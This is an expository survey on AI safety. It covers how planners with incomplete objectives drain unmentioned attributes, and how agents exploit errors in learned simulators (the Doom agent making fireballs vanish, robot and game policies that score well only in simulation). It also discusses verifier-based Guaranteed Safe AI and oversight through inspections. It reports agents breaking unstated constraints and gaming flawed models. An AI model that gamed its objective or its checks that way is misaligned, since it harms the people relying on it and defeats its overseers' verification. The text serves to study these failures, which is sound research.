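Including every attribute in an objective helps only if the objective weighs them roughly correctly. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) imagine a restaurant planner that has accurate data on both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, and whose objective includes both. Because cheap ingredients allow more meals, the planner may still sacrifice satisfaction entirely. They prove that when the possible states are bounded, an objective that includes every attribute but trades them off wrongly can push the true value down to that of the worst state in which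 no attribute can be raised without lowering another.

In the four-attribute example, giving the first two attributes twice the weight of the others does little harm, since the planner's choice is still worth 6.57. At nearly six times the weight, the choice is worth the same as the starting state, and at ten times it is worth 5.36, which is less. Cross and colleagues note that they have proved only that such bad objectives exist, and that estimating how often training would produce one requires assumptions they don't make.

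### How far the true value can fall

The loss in the example is limited because no attribute can go below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem concerns attributes that can fall much further. It requires that, for every level of true value *u*, the states that satisfy the resource limit and are worth at least *u* form a compact set. Roughly, a large enough change in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or worth less than *u*. If and only if this condition holds, optimising any objective that omits an attribute eventually brings the true value down to *u* or below, for every *u*, however low, provided that the lowest possible level of an omitted attribute is low enough. The result doesn't depend on which algorithm the planner uses.

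They also give a simpler sufficient condition. The *sensitivity* of an attribute *s*ᵢ is the true value gained per unit of resource spent on it, or (∂*U*/∂*s*ᵢ)/(∂*C*/∂*s*ᵢ), where *U* is true value and *C* is resource use. The theorem applies if sensitivity falls towards zero as the attribute grows and some technical conditions hold. The result depends largely on these diminishing returns. If the true value in the four-attribute example were just the number of units in use, every complete division of the 12 units would be worth 12, and draining two attributes would not reduce the true value.

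They simulate a system that recommends content to users. The attributes are advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The system starts with high diversity and well-being, but its objective counts only revenue and engagement quality. True value rises at first, levels off and then falls quickly. The same eventually happens for each of the six pairs of attributes that the objective could count.

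The formula determines the size of the eventual loss. The best total is 20, with 5 of each attribute. A system that maximises the sum of two attributes and leaves nothing for the others reaches about 7.07 of each, a total of 14.1. The simulation illustrates the theorem with invented quantities, so it can't show how much real platforms lose.

The philosopher Sven Neth objects in *Against Proxy Optimization* that the theorem shows only that optimising an incomplete objective would do harm if the features' lowest levels were low enough, and they may not be. In his example, two features *x* and *y* can't fall below zero, must satisfy 2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20, and are worth *x* + *y*. Maximising *x* alone leads to a value of about 4.25, which is a loss for someone who starts at (3, 3), worth 6, and a gain for someone who starts at (2, 2), worth 4. He adds that the compactness condition excludes any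 measure of true value that has a lower limit, although the same failure can occur with such measures. The theorem also concerns only the long run and gives no estimate of how soon the decline begins.

Reviewers of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) raised related doubts before publication. In the reviews published by NeurIPS, one reviewer took the theorem to say roughly that an optimal agent does arbitrarily badly if some arbitrarily bad region exists. NeurIPS's summary of the reviews also includes a concern about whether the results apply to current real-world settings.

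These criticisms weaken the claim of unlimited harm much more than the claim about unmentioned attributes, which rests on the shorter proof. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper on training language models with rewards, proves a weaker result. If a reward leaves out a term, the behaviour that is best for it is strictly worse, measured by the full reward, than the best available behaviour. This does not show how far value falls, but little more is needed to cause problems for checked planning, because if the missing item is something like ambulance access, its lowest possible level is bad enough.

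### From a score to a list of limits

A safety specification sets limits on plans rather than ranking them, and the planner looks for the highest-scoring plan within those limits. In the four-attribute example, requiring at least 1 unit of each unmentioned attribute raises the true value from 4.90 to 6.47. The planner still reduces both of these attributes to exactly 1 unit, because it can use anything above the minimum to raise its score.

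If the specification protects only the third attribute, the fourth still goes to zero, as it did with no specification. The verifier's proof is valid because the plan stays within every limit in the specification. Choosing the third attribute's minimum more carefully doesn't solve this. In this example, the best minimum is 4 units, which gives a true value of 6.00, less than the 6.10 from a crude minimum of half a unit on each of the two attributes.

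A limit on one attribute can also shift the burden onto attributes without one. Suppose a planner needs only 5 units for each mentioned attribute, which leaves 2 units for the two unmentioned ones. Without limits, it might leave 1 unit for each of those. If the third attribute must get at least 2 units, the planner has to leave the fourth with nothing.

This could happen even if the world model predicted the fall in the fourth attribute perfectly, as long as nobody wrote a limit for that attribute. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise warned in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (2022) that such omissions may become more common. Engineers have often written a planning model by hand and developed the goal along with it, so they knew everything the model contained. When a program learns the model from data, the person who sets the goal may know little about what is in it and may never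 have thought closely about the situation it describes.

Klassen and colleagues list six ways in which goals end up incomplete or wrong:

- The person doesn't realise that a side effect is possible. Someone who asks a robot to cross a room may not think of the vase in its way.
- The person misunderstands what a term in the model refers to, such as how small an object must be to count as "small".
- The person doesn't know that the model has a term for the thing they want to protect.
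- The model has no such term, so nobody can write the limit directly.
- The model wrongly shows the side effect to be impossible, and the person relies on that.
- The person expects the planner to fill in the gaps with common sense, as another human would.

The delivery planner's missing congestion term is a case of the fourth kind. The third kind is easier to fix because the information is already in the model. Klassen and colleagues point out that a model with a large vocabulary may describe side effects that the person never considered. In their example, a robot truck leaks oil on its way to a factory, blocking the paths of a beaver and a raccoon. The goal is only to reach the factory, but the model records which squares are oily and how oil affects the animals' movement. A planning program can therefore look for plans that change fewer facts, or that leave more of the animals' possible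 goals within reach. Here, the truck does better by cleaning up a few squares. However, they wrote this model by hand, and they say the method needs learned models with vocabularies rich enough to describe side effects as well as goals.

Recent evidence suggests that users can't rely on an agent's common sense to fill gaps in their instructions. *AM-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents on tasks with incomplete instructions. When the instructions left out a constraint, the agents complied in only 4.7% of runs. They finished the task but broke the constraint in 77.5%, and broke it without finishing in the other 17.8%. When the constraint was present but ambiguous, they complied in 46.6% of runs. When the gap was in the goal or the background information, compliance stayed above 90%. The lowest figure is not surprising, since an agent can respect an unstated constraint only by guessing it, finding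 it out or avoiding a violation by chance. The benchmark shows that agents usually break limits left out of their instructions, but it doesn't test whether they drain resources from what the instructions omit.

### Holding attributes fixed and updating the objective

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. One is to make the planner keep every unmentioned attribute at its starting level. If the objective measures true value correctly with those attributes held fixed, any gain in the score is an equal gain in true value. In the four-attribute example, this stops the planner at (4, 4, 2, 2), with a true value of 6.83, close to the best possible. They acknowledge that keeping a planner from affecting a large and unknown set of attributes is hard. Designers who could list them all could have put them in the specification. Penalties for changing the world in general are meant to avoid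 the need for such a list.

The other remedy is for people to inspect the state of the world regularly and then keep the objective, replace it or switch the planner off. Inspections alone guarantee nothing. In the worst case, the planner could ruin an unmentioned attribute for a tiny gain in a mentioned one before the next inspection, so the only safe course would be to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient planner, one that lowers unmentioned attributes only to free resources that it then uses. People can then make the objective count the attributes that currently have the highest sensitivity. Every small step that raises the score also raises the true value, as long as the planner changes the world only slightly between inspections. The planner must also not interfere with people's ability to change the objective.

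At (4, 4, 2, 2), the third and fourth attributes have a higher sensitivity than the first two, about 0.35 against 0.25. If an overseer switched the objective to the third and fourth, the planner would move units to them and pass through the best division, (3, 3, 3, 3). If nobody intervened, it would continue until the first two attributes had nothing.

Combining the remedies avoids this overshoot. At each inspection, the objective counts only the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the planner holds all the others fixed. Starting from (4, 4, 2, 2), it could balance the first and third attributes to reach (3, 4, 3, 2), then balance the second and fourth to reach (3, 3, 3, 3). Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the procedure converges to the best state if true value and the resource limit are suitably smooth and curved.

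The second remedy and the combination both assume that people can judge which attributes matter most in the state they see, even though they couldn't write a complete objective in advance. This is plausible, because noticing that the ambulances are late is easier than thinking of ambulances beforehand. But inspections help only if the harm shows up before it is permanent. The planner in this model also changes the world gradually, whereas a planner that compares finished plans can propose (6, 6, 0, 0) immediately. To use the remedy with that kind of planner, operators would have to approve and carry out plans in short stages, and a verifier's proof about a complete plan doesn't provide those stages.

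### Spare resources, weak search and attributes that help each other

The argument depends on the attributes sharing a limited resource. Some improvements involve no such trade-off, for example when a better route saves both fuel and time. Plentiful resources also reduce the damage, but the planner may still drain the unmentioned attributes. If the four attributes shared 100 units, it would end at (50, 50, 0, 0), which is worth 14.14. That is far more than the 5.66 at the start, but less than the 16.69 it had reached just before the draining began. If the fourth attribute concerns safety, adding its square root to the others understates the loss, and the gain elsewhere does little to make up for it.

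The argument also needs strong optimisation, because a planner that stopped searching once it had used the spare units would do almost as well as possible. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a different model, where an AI system knows its environment and maximises a fixed, imperfect objective that depends only on outcomes. Under the paper's conditions, simple or random behaviour is safe and a sufficiently capable system causes a catastrophe, while a system with the right limits on its capability produces valuable results. The catastrophe depends partly on the assumption that optimising an arbitrary objective would leave the world much worse than it is today. Limited capability also helps in the four-attribute example, but the limit is hard to set because the planner's score rises smoothly past the point where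 the true value peaks, so the operators cannot tell from the score when to stop.

Finally, omissions do more harm if attributes are complementary, so that people value them only in combination. If the true value were the product of the four attributes, it would rise from 16 at the start to 64 with the spare units used, and then fall to 0. But attributes can also help to produce one another, which the model excludes by assuming that lowering any attribute frees resources. If tired drivers deliver fewer parcels, a planner that counts deliveries has a reason to let them rest, even though its objective doesn't mention rest. It would give them only as much rest as the deliveries require, which may be less than they need. Similarly, it would keep roads clear for ambulances only as far as this also sped up the trucks.

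## Agents that exploit errors in learned simulators

In the four-attribute example, the planner predicted every result correctly and still did harm, because its objective left things out. According to the fourth premise, when a planner's predictions are wrong, choosing the highest-scoring plan also selects for those errors. Researchers can measure this effect in *reinforcement learning*, where a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Trials on a real robot are slow, and failures break things, so some developers first train a neural network to imitate the environment and let the program practise there. This *learned simulator* is a world model fitted to data. The training procedure tries many policies in the simulator and keeps the ones that score well, much as a planner does with plans. Developers can then run the same policy in the real environment and compare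 the two scores.

### A shooting game without fireballs

In *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent entirely inside a learned simulator of a scene from the shooting game Doom. Monsters at the far end of a room throw fireballs, and the player dodges them by moving left or right. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. The task counts as solved if the average score over 100 runs is above 750, or about 20 seconds according to the longer version of the paper, *World Models* (2018).

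The simulator was trained on 10,000 recorded runs of a player moving at random. One network learned to compress each picture into 64 numbers. A second learned to use those numbers and the player's move to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player was about to die. By taking its own predictions as input, the second network can simulate a whole game without the original program. The agent had only 1,088 adjustable numbers. An evolutionary algorithm tested 64 variants of it at a time inside the simulator and shifted its search towards the better ones.

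In early experiments, the agent learned to move in ways that kept the monsters from firing at all during some simulated runs. When a fireball did begin to form, the agent moved in a way that made it vanish. Neither method works in the real game. The agent could do this because it received the second network's internal memory along with the compressed picture, so it could learn which movements pushed that memory into a harmless state. A planner that searches its own world model has similar access to the model's internal state.

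Ha and Schmidhuber countered this by making the simulator random. The second network predicts a range of possible next pictures, and the simulator draws one of them. A temperature setting, τ, controls how random the draw is. The researchers trained agents at five temperatures and tested each agent in the real game. The figures after ± show how much the scores varied.

| Temperature τ | Steps survived in the simulator | Steps survived in the real game |
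|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

A player who moves at random survives about 210 steps in the real game, so the two agents with nearly perfect simulated scores had learned nothing that helped in the real game. Anyone who chose the temperature by simulated score would have picked the worst agent. Ha and Schmidhuber could identify 1.15 as the best setting only because they could test the agents in the real game.

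More randomness helped for two reasons. At a temperature of 0.10, the simulator nearly always continues with its most likely prediction, and since a monster is usually not firing, no monster ever fires. Raising the temperature made the monsters fire again. It also made the simulator's response to any movement less predictable, so tricks that depended on an exact response stopped working. At 1.15, the simulated game was harder than the real one, and an agent that could cope with it did better in the real one. At 1.30, it was so hard that the agent learned less.

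These results support the fourth premise less uniformly than people who retell them tend to suggest. At a temperature of 0.10, every policy gets a nearly perfect score because there are no fireballs. The simulator is therefore as wrong about a randomly chosen policy as about the selected one, and selection did not add to the error. The vanishing fireballs are the real case of model exploitation, since the agent had to find the movements that made them vanish, but Ha and Schmidhuber don't report how often this happened. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which retells the case, describes an agent in this position as one that "optimizes against the quirks of a neural network".

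### Short runs and a price on the unfamiliar

Later researchers mostly tried to keep the agent close to situations that the simulator had learned from. In *When to Trust Your Model*, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) started each simulated run from a state recorded in the real environment and continued it for only a few steps, so errors had little time to build up. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) explains that the real recordings both train the simulator and supply starting points at which it is likely to be accurate. The longer a run continues, the further it can drift from them. Janner and colleagues reported that their method learned from less real experience than earlier methods with learned simulators and eventually performed as well as the best methods without one. However, the worst-case version of their theory implied that real data is always preferable, and they could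 justify using the simulator only after adding a measured estimate of how well it generalised.

Short runs work best when the agent can keep collecting real data. Two methods from 2020 deal with the harder case, in which developers have a fixed set of recordings and can't gather more. *MOPO* (2020) lowers the reward wherever the simulator is uncertain. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 text, gives the general form as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes it:

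adjusted reward = *r*(*s*, *a*) − λ*u*(*s*, *a*)

Here *r*(*s*, *a*) is the reward that the simulator predicts for action *a* in state *s*, *u*(*s*, *a*) is its uncertainty about what happens next, and λ sets how heavily that uncertainty is penalized. Developers usually estimate *u* by training several models on the same recordings and measuring how much their predictions differ. Suppose a familiar plan has a predicted reward of 6 and a disagreement of 0.5, and an unfamiliar one has a predicted reward of 10 and a disagreement of 3. If λ is 1, the unfamiliar plan still scores higher after the penalty (7 versus 5.5), but if λ is 2, it scores lower (4 versus 5).

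*MOReL* (2020) treats a state and action as unknown if its models' predictions differ by more than a threshold. According to *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the simulated run then jumps to a state called HALT, which has a large negative reward and no exit. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead ends the run at an unfamiliar step, so the agent receives no further reward.

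Both 2020 papers prove performance guarantees. The policy that MOPO produces does about as well as any policy that stays where *u* is small. The guarantee therefore depends on how reliable *u* is, and disagreement between models is a poor guide to errors that they share. If the depot's engineers fitted five models to their records of fleets of up to four trucks, and none of the models had a term for congestion, all five would predict the same clear road for twenty trucks, so the disagreement and the penalty would both be zero.

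### A robot that never fell in its simulator

*Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) combines this kind of penalty, adapted from MOPO, with a learned simulator of a legged robot. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) used the developers' released code to rebuild the simulator for the four-legged ANYmal D and trained walking policies inside it. He then tested the policies in a separate physics simulation, which stood in for the real robot.

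The released recording contains 200 seconds of walking and no falls. Singh trained simulators on it that were accurate on held-out parts of the recording. Policies run in these simulators fell in at most 0.2% of 512 episodes, but the same policies fell in all 80 episodes in the physics simulation. A verifier using the learned simulator would have passed them under the specification "falls in fewer than 1% of runs". The situations these policies reached in the learned simulator were also 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the recording than those reached by the developers' own walking policy.

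The penalty did not solve this. With five models and the uncertainty estimate in place, one policy stood still and another fell in every episode. In a different simulator, which Singh trained on 6 million steps from the physics simulation, the penalty came to outweigh any reward for walking, and the policy learned to exploit this by ending the simulated run at once. The uncertainty estimate ranked errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 at 100 steps, but greatly understated their size. The true outcome should have been within one standard deviation of the prediction 68% of the time, but it was within that range only 4.6% of the time.

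More accurate short-term predictions did not help either. Singh made 18 copies of the developers' trained simulator, which does produce policies that walk, and adjusted each slightly with new data. All 18 predicted the robot's motion one and eight steps ahead better than the original, but 13 produced policies that failed. The test that ranked the simulators most accurately was to run the developers' walking policy inside each one and see how well it walked. But that requires a trusted policy, which a planner facing a new task doesn't have.

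Singh tested one robot on flat ground, only in simulation, and trained the policies briefly on a laptop. Even policies trained in the developers' simulator fell in 31% to 45% of episodes. He also traced some failures of his own simulators to design mistakes. Some of the falls therefore reflect poor training, and we can't tell from the audit how many.

### Training that lowers the real score

In *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, Kieto (2026) used a much larger game, in which two teams of five heroes fight over three lanes guarded by towers. Kieto trained a small neural network to simulate the whole game from 2,000 recorded matches, then trained a policy for one team entirely inside this simulator, in runs of 1,400 steps, and tested it in the real game against the built-in opponent.

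Practice in the simulator helped at first, but further training made the policy worse. In two runs, the policy repeatedly rose to about 30 wins in 60 real games, then fell to between zero and eight within four to six updates. During the collapse, reward in the simulator barely tracked real results, with a correlation of 0.23, and the number of simulated deaths was no better a guide. Kills and deaths in the real game dropped together with wins because the policy was learning to avoid fights. Avoiding fights scored well because the simulator gave too much reward for safely collected experience points and the reward function penalised deaths. Of these cases, this one supports the fourth premise most clearly, since the model and the objective stayed much the same while more selection lowered the true value.

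Kieto also found that the original simulator predicted about the right number of falling towers on matches like those it had learned from, but 1.79 times the true number on the final policy's matches. Some of this gap comes from the difference between those matches and the simulator's training data rather than from exploitation, since the final policy had practised mostly in later, corrected versions of the simulator.

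Two changes stopped the collapse. Kieto kept training the simulator on the policy's latest real matches, which cut the excess of falling towers from 79% to 16%. Kieto also removed the penalty for deaths and added one for straying from the policy that had so far done best in the real game. The final policy won 70.2% of 600 new matches. It won none from the other side of the map, where the supplied opponent also loses every match against itself. In a controlled comparison, the policy won 49.0% of matches after 40 further updates in the original simulator and 58.2% after the same training in the corrected one.

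These remedies took about 46,000 real matches. Trying that many versions and keeping the best is feasible in a game, but not when planning a city's water supply. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) proposes a more systematic method, which pits the simulator against a policy chosen to maximize the gap between the policy's simulated and true value. The simulator then learns to close the gaps that planners would find, although measuring a policy's true value still requires evidence from the real environment.

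Errors in learned simulators don't always ruin the result. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, cites Dreamer 4, an agent that learned long sequences of behaviour in Minecraft from recorded data, but notes that such methods remain limited by the accuracy of the model and the coverage of the data.

### Exploitation without an instrumental incentive

A narrow objective and a search for high scores were enough to produce each of these failures, without any reason for the agent to seek power. The Doom agent could move in only two directions within one room and had no way to gather anything. Staying alive was its whole objective, not a means to another goal. The robot's policies were rewarded for following a walking command. The heroes in Kieto's game do collect experience points, but the policy was rewarded for these directly, so it did not have to learn that they were useful.

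This matters for the reply that bounded objectives would make checked planning safe. Such objectives could remove a planner's reason to gather trucks or servers, which would keep it inside the checked range more often. It would still choose among the remaining plans by their predicted scores. The Doom score was already bounded, with a cap of 2,100. But the experiments don't show whether an incentive to gain resources makes exploitation worse, because none of them compares agents with and without this incentive.

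### When a model puts two plans in the wrong order

*World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) suggests judging a learned simulator by whether it ranks policies in the same order as the real robot does, because a policy optimised in the simulator can bring out errors that ordinary tests miss. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) turns this idea into a definition. It uses Markov decision processes with finitely many states and actions, and compares two models of how actions lead to next states. One of them can be the real world and the other the planner's world model. Write *J*(π) for the total reward that policy π can expect, with later rewards discounted. The pair is *exploitable* if there are two policies π and π′ such that

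*J*\_real(π) > *J*\_real(π′) and *J*\_model(π′) > *J*\_model(π).

That is, one policy does strictly better in the model, and the other does strictly better in the real world. This happens at the depot if congestion also delays the trucks, so that a fleet of twenty can expect two deliveries instead of the predicted ten, and a fleet of five can expect 2.25 instead of the predicted 2.5. The model then ranks the two fleets in the wrong order.

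An imperfect model would still be safe to plan with if it treated some policies as equally good when one is really better, but never ranked a worse policy above a better one. The paper proves that when the set of available policies contains an *open subset*, the only such simplification is a model that rates all the policies the same. An open subset contains a policy together with every policy that differs from it by small enough changes in the probabilities of its actions. On such a set, either the two models rank all the policies identically, or one of them rates all the policies the same, or there is a reversal.

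The proof uses the fact that a policy's value is a ratio of two polynomials in its action probabilities. Such functions are smooth, and a relationship that holds between them throughout a small region tends to hold everywhere. At any policy, each model has a direction of change that raises the value fastest. If these two directions differ, some change raises the value under one model and lowers it under the other. Small steps from the policy along this change and in the opposite direction then give two policies that the models rank in opposite orders. If the two directions agree throughout the open subset, the relationship extends to all policies, so the models must rank all policies the same way.

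Restricting the planner to good policies doesn't avoid this, because the set of policies whose value is within some fixed amount of the best also contains an open subset, however small the amount. So does the set of policies that nearly always take the same action in the same state.

The theorem doesn't apply to a planner that compares a fixed list of plans, because the list is finite. For faulty objectives, Skalse and colleagues showed in 2022 that, under mild conditions, any finite set of policies allows a second, different reward function that never reverses the ranking of the first. The exploitability paper shows that the same conditions don't guarantee an equivalent for world models. In its counterexample, one policy earns the full reward at every step whatever the model, one earns nothing, and one always comes out in between. Every model ranks these three policies the same way, so model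 errors don't mislead the planner. The counterexample rules out only a general guarantee that some model will both simplify the world and be safe.

A simplified model can therefore be safe for some finite lists and unsafe for others. The depot's model is correct about fleets of zero to four trucks, but if the list also includes five and twenty, it ranks those two in the wrong order. The paper leaves open which tasks and which finite lists allow a safe simplification.

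The existence of a reversal doesn't show that a planner will select the wrong policy. Suppose the model scores three plans at 10, 3 and 2, and their true values are 10, 2 and 3. The model ranks the last two in the wrong order, but the planner still proposes the first, which is the best. The result about near-optimal policies is similarly limited if "near-optimal" refers to true value, because every policy in the set is then almost as good as the best one, and a planner confined to that set loses little by choosing wrongly. The theorem doesn't include a search procedure or give the probability that a search ends at a reversed pair. The paper acknowledges that small, rare reversals are unlikely to matter for safety. Kieto's collapsing policy is better evidence about selection, even though it comes from a single game.

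### How far ahead a model can be trusted

Because tiny reversals are harmless, the paper also defines a graded version. Two models are ε-exploitable if one policy beats another by more than ε under the first model and loses to it by more than ε under the second. The paper then derives a *safe horizon*, the furthest a planner can look ahead with a guarantee against reversals of that size:

*H* = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

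- ε is the largest reversal that the designer will tolerate. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, so ε = 1 is worth one step at full reward.
- δ is the worst error in the model. For each state and action, take the probabilities that the two models assign to each possible next state, add up the absolute differences, and halve the sum. The largest result over all states and actions is δ. It lies between 0 (identical models) and 1 (no overlap at all for some action).
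- *H* is a number of steps. The guarantee holds if the planner's effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is no greater than *H*. Here γ is the discount factor, so γ = 0.9 means an effective horizon of 10 steps.

With ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, the square root is √400 = 20, and *H* is (2 + 20)/2 = 11 steps. With δ = 0.0001, the root is 200 and *H* is 101. Making the model a hundred times more accurate therefore lengthens the horizon only about tenfold.

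| Worst error δ | Safe horizon for ε = 1 | Safe horizon for ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.1 |
| 0.01 | 11 | 3.7 |
| 0.0001 | 101 | 32.2 |
| 0.000001 | 1,001 | 316.8 |

The formula for *H* comes from a bound on how much a policy's value can differ between the two models. If *h* is the effective horizon, the difference is at most *B* = *h* − *h*/(1 + (*h* − 1)δ). For the models to rank two policies in opposite orders, each by a margin of more than ε, the differences for the two policies must add up to more than 2ε. This is impossible if *B* is at most ε. Setting *B* equal to ε and solving for *h* gives *H*. If *h* = 11 and δ = 0.01, then *B* = 11 − 11/1.1 = 1.

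Nobody can improve this bound without further assumptions, because a simple world reaches it. A planner starts in a state that gives a reward of 1 per step. One action keeps it there, and the other has probability δ of moving it permanently to a state with no reward. The model has the two actions swapped. With δ = 0.01 and an effective horizon of 11, the risky action has a value of 11 in the model and a true value of 10. With a horizon of 100, the values are 100 and about 50.

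This gives some support to the reply from bounded objectives when the objective has a time limit. A planner that looks ahead only a few steps can't make large ranking errors with a fairly accurate model, and a short horizon can also weaken the incentive to keep options open, as it did in the theorems of Turner and colleagues. A cap on the score helps less, because the formula already assumes a reward of at most 1 per step and the reversals still occur.

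To use the formula, a designer has to know δ, but testing a model in its checked range only measures its typical error in familiar situations. Suppose the warehouse robot's model is perfect except on wet floors, where it is completely wrong. Then δ is 1 and the safe horizon is two steps, however rarely the floor is wet. Measuring δ directly would take a very large number of trials. If an event never occurs in about 300 trials, an engineer can be 95% confident that its probability is below 1%. The same confidence that it is below 0.01% takes about 30,000 trials, and measuring δ would require that many for every action in every state.

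The definition of δ assumes that both models have the same set of states and differ only in their probabilities, so δ doesn't measure errors caused by a missing variable, such as the depot model's lack of a state for a blocked road. The formula also protects only the ranking by reward. Damage to something outside the objective, such as the ambulance's journey, can be as large as before, and so can any harm after the horizon ends.

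In practice, longer horizons may be much safer than the formula suggests, because the formula guards against the worst case. Kieto's policy practised in runs of 1,400 steps. If that counts as its horizon, the formula with ε = 1 allows a worst error of only about one in two million. The errors Kieto measured were far larger, and the policy still won most of its matches. But it relied on constant correction from real play and collapsed without it.

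Estimating error separately for each part of the model would keep one inaccurate region from determining how the agent treats the whole model. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes that an agent keep updating such estimates as it collects data, and that the estimates determine how far ahead it may plan and when the verifier must intervene. In the paper's example, a delivery robot trained mainly in a warehouse's main corridor finds a high-scoring route through a rarely used shortcut. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe because the robot has never met the forklifts that drive there. A verifier prevents a collision by marking the route as uncertified.

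Delgrange offers this as a research agenda and has not tested it. Its appeal is that the verifier needs no information about forklifts, only evidence that the robot has little experience of the shortcut. But the record of that experience must include the variable that matters. A corridor the robot has crossed a thousand times by day may be unfamiliar at night, and a record that omits the time of day would make it look well tested.

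## Guaranteed Safe AI: plans checked against a world model

In the Doom and walking experiments, nothing checked the selected policy before it acted in the environment. Guaranteed safe AI would add a verifier to do this. The name comes from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper by seventeen researchers. One of them is Omohundro, whose work on AI drives began the argument about instrumental incentives.

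The paper's formal definition has four parts. A policy chooses each action based on everything the system has observed and done. The world model takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what could happen next. The safety specification gives each combination of policy and world model a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that nobody gets hurt. The verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system meets the definition if the result lies in a range people have chosen to permit.

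A less formal version adds that the world model should include every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, allow for more than could really happen. The delivery planner's model fails this condition because it has no term for the delays that trucks can cause ambulances. But its engineers would have believed it met the condition, and the verifier's proof would have been just as valid.

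Dalrymple and colleagues accept much of the argument about selection. They write that measurable stand-ins for concepts such as harm are subject to Goodhart's law, so a specification may have to be highly accurate if the system is good at planning. They also say developers should assume that powerful AI will create unprecedented situations. They use this point to argue against relying on tests, but it applies equally to a world model fitted to past experience.

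"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models by how much safety each kind would provide. Level 0 is having no model, and Level 1 is a learned black-box simulator, like the one Ha and Schmidhuber trained for Doom. Level 3 consists of causal models fully audited by human experts, and Level 4 of models formally verified against the laws of physics. The failures of learned simulators are therefore evidence about the weakest kind of world model on the scale. The stronger kinds are harder to obtain, and the paper concedes that people may not be able to write a good enough model by hand for something like the world economy.

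Dalrymple, writing as davidad, had earlier drafted a more ambitious version in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. In this design, AI systems help people build a formal world model and specify what they want in terms of that model. Another system uses both to plan, and others act in real time. The design aims to bring the world safely through the period in which careless AI development could cause a catastrophe. A footnote mentions an initial phase in which the agent builds "planetary-scale infrastructure". A plan of that size would need enormous resources and go far outside any range in which the model had been checked.

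The draft rests on four hypotheses. The first is that people can build a sufficiently accurate world model that they also understand. The second is that some measurable features of the future imply safety if they all stay near zero, and that keeping them there is feasible. The third is that verification at this scale can become practical. The fourth is that time limits can stop the system from imposing arrangements that nobody can later undo. In davidad's view, if any hypothesis is false, people will find out before deployment, so the attempt will fail without causing a catastrophe. The delivery planner shows how the first hypothesis could be false without people finding out in time, since no test within the checked range could have revealed the missing term.

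### A footnote about errors per step

Dalrymple and colleagues answer doubts about the world model partly with a formula in a footnote. Suppose the specification covers *n* steps, and there is reason to believe that the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A policy that provably satisfies the specification in the model will then satisfy it in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^*n*, the minimum chance that the model is right for all *n* steps. With ε = 0.001 and *n* = 100, this is 0.999^100, or about 90%.

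The formula holds if ε bounds the chance of an error at each step of the policy that the system actually carries out. It also holds if ε is a worst case over all states and actions, like the δ that set the safe horizon for learned simulators. If the model and the real world run side by side from the same state, each step separates them with probability at most δ. Until they separate, the policy receives the same observations and takes the same actions in both. After *n* steps they still agree with probability at least (1 − δ)^*n*, however the planner chose the policy.

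In practice, people would estimate ε from experience, but the plan the planner selects can have a higher error rate than past plans did. In a constructed example, the model is always right in familiar situations and wrong in 10% of steps in unfamiliar ones. Past plans spent one step in 100 in unfamiliar situations, so the average error was 0.1% per step, which is the ε in the calculation above. The planner then selects a plan that spends more of its 100 steps in unfamiliar situations.

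| Unfamiliar steps out of 100 | Chance that the model is right throughout |
|---|---|
| 1 (as in past plans) | 90% |
| 5 | 59% |
| 20 | 12% |
| 100 | 0.003% |

The proof is valid in every row, and the 0.1% correctly summarizes past plans. The mistake is to apply that figure to a plan that the planner picked for its score. The worst case of 10% would be correct for every plan, but it would guarantee only 0.003%, even for the plans that people have carried out for years.

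A verifier could do better by calculating the risk separately for each plan. Until the model makes its first error, it correctly predicts which situations the plan will enter, so the verifier can count the unfamiliar steps and assign each a 10% risk. It would then estimate the third plan's risk at 12% and reject it. But the verifier would have to recognise which steps are unfamiliar and know the model's error rate on them, and people have the least data about those situations.

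Nate Soares, who built the region model with Benson-Tilsen, made a related point in a comment on davidad's draft. He summarised the plan using a standard puzzle, in which an AI must put two strawberries on a plate that are identical at the cellular but not the molecular level, without having any other large effect. People would build a layered world model, from quantum chemistry up to strawberries and plates. A capable program that nobody has to trust would then search for a policy and a proof that it works. Soares listed some difficulties he considered obvious, including that anything able to find such a policy is putting "adversarial pressure on your theorem".

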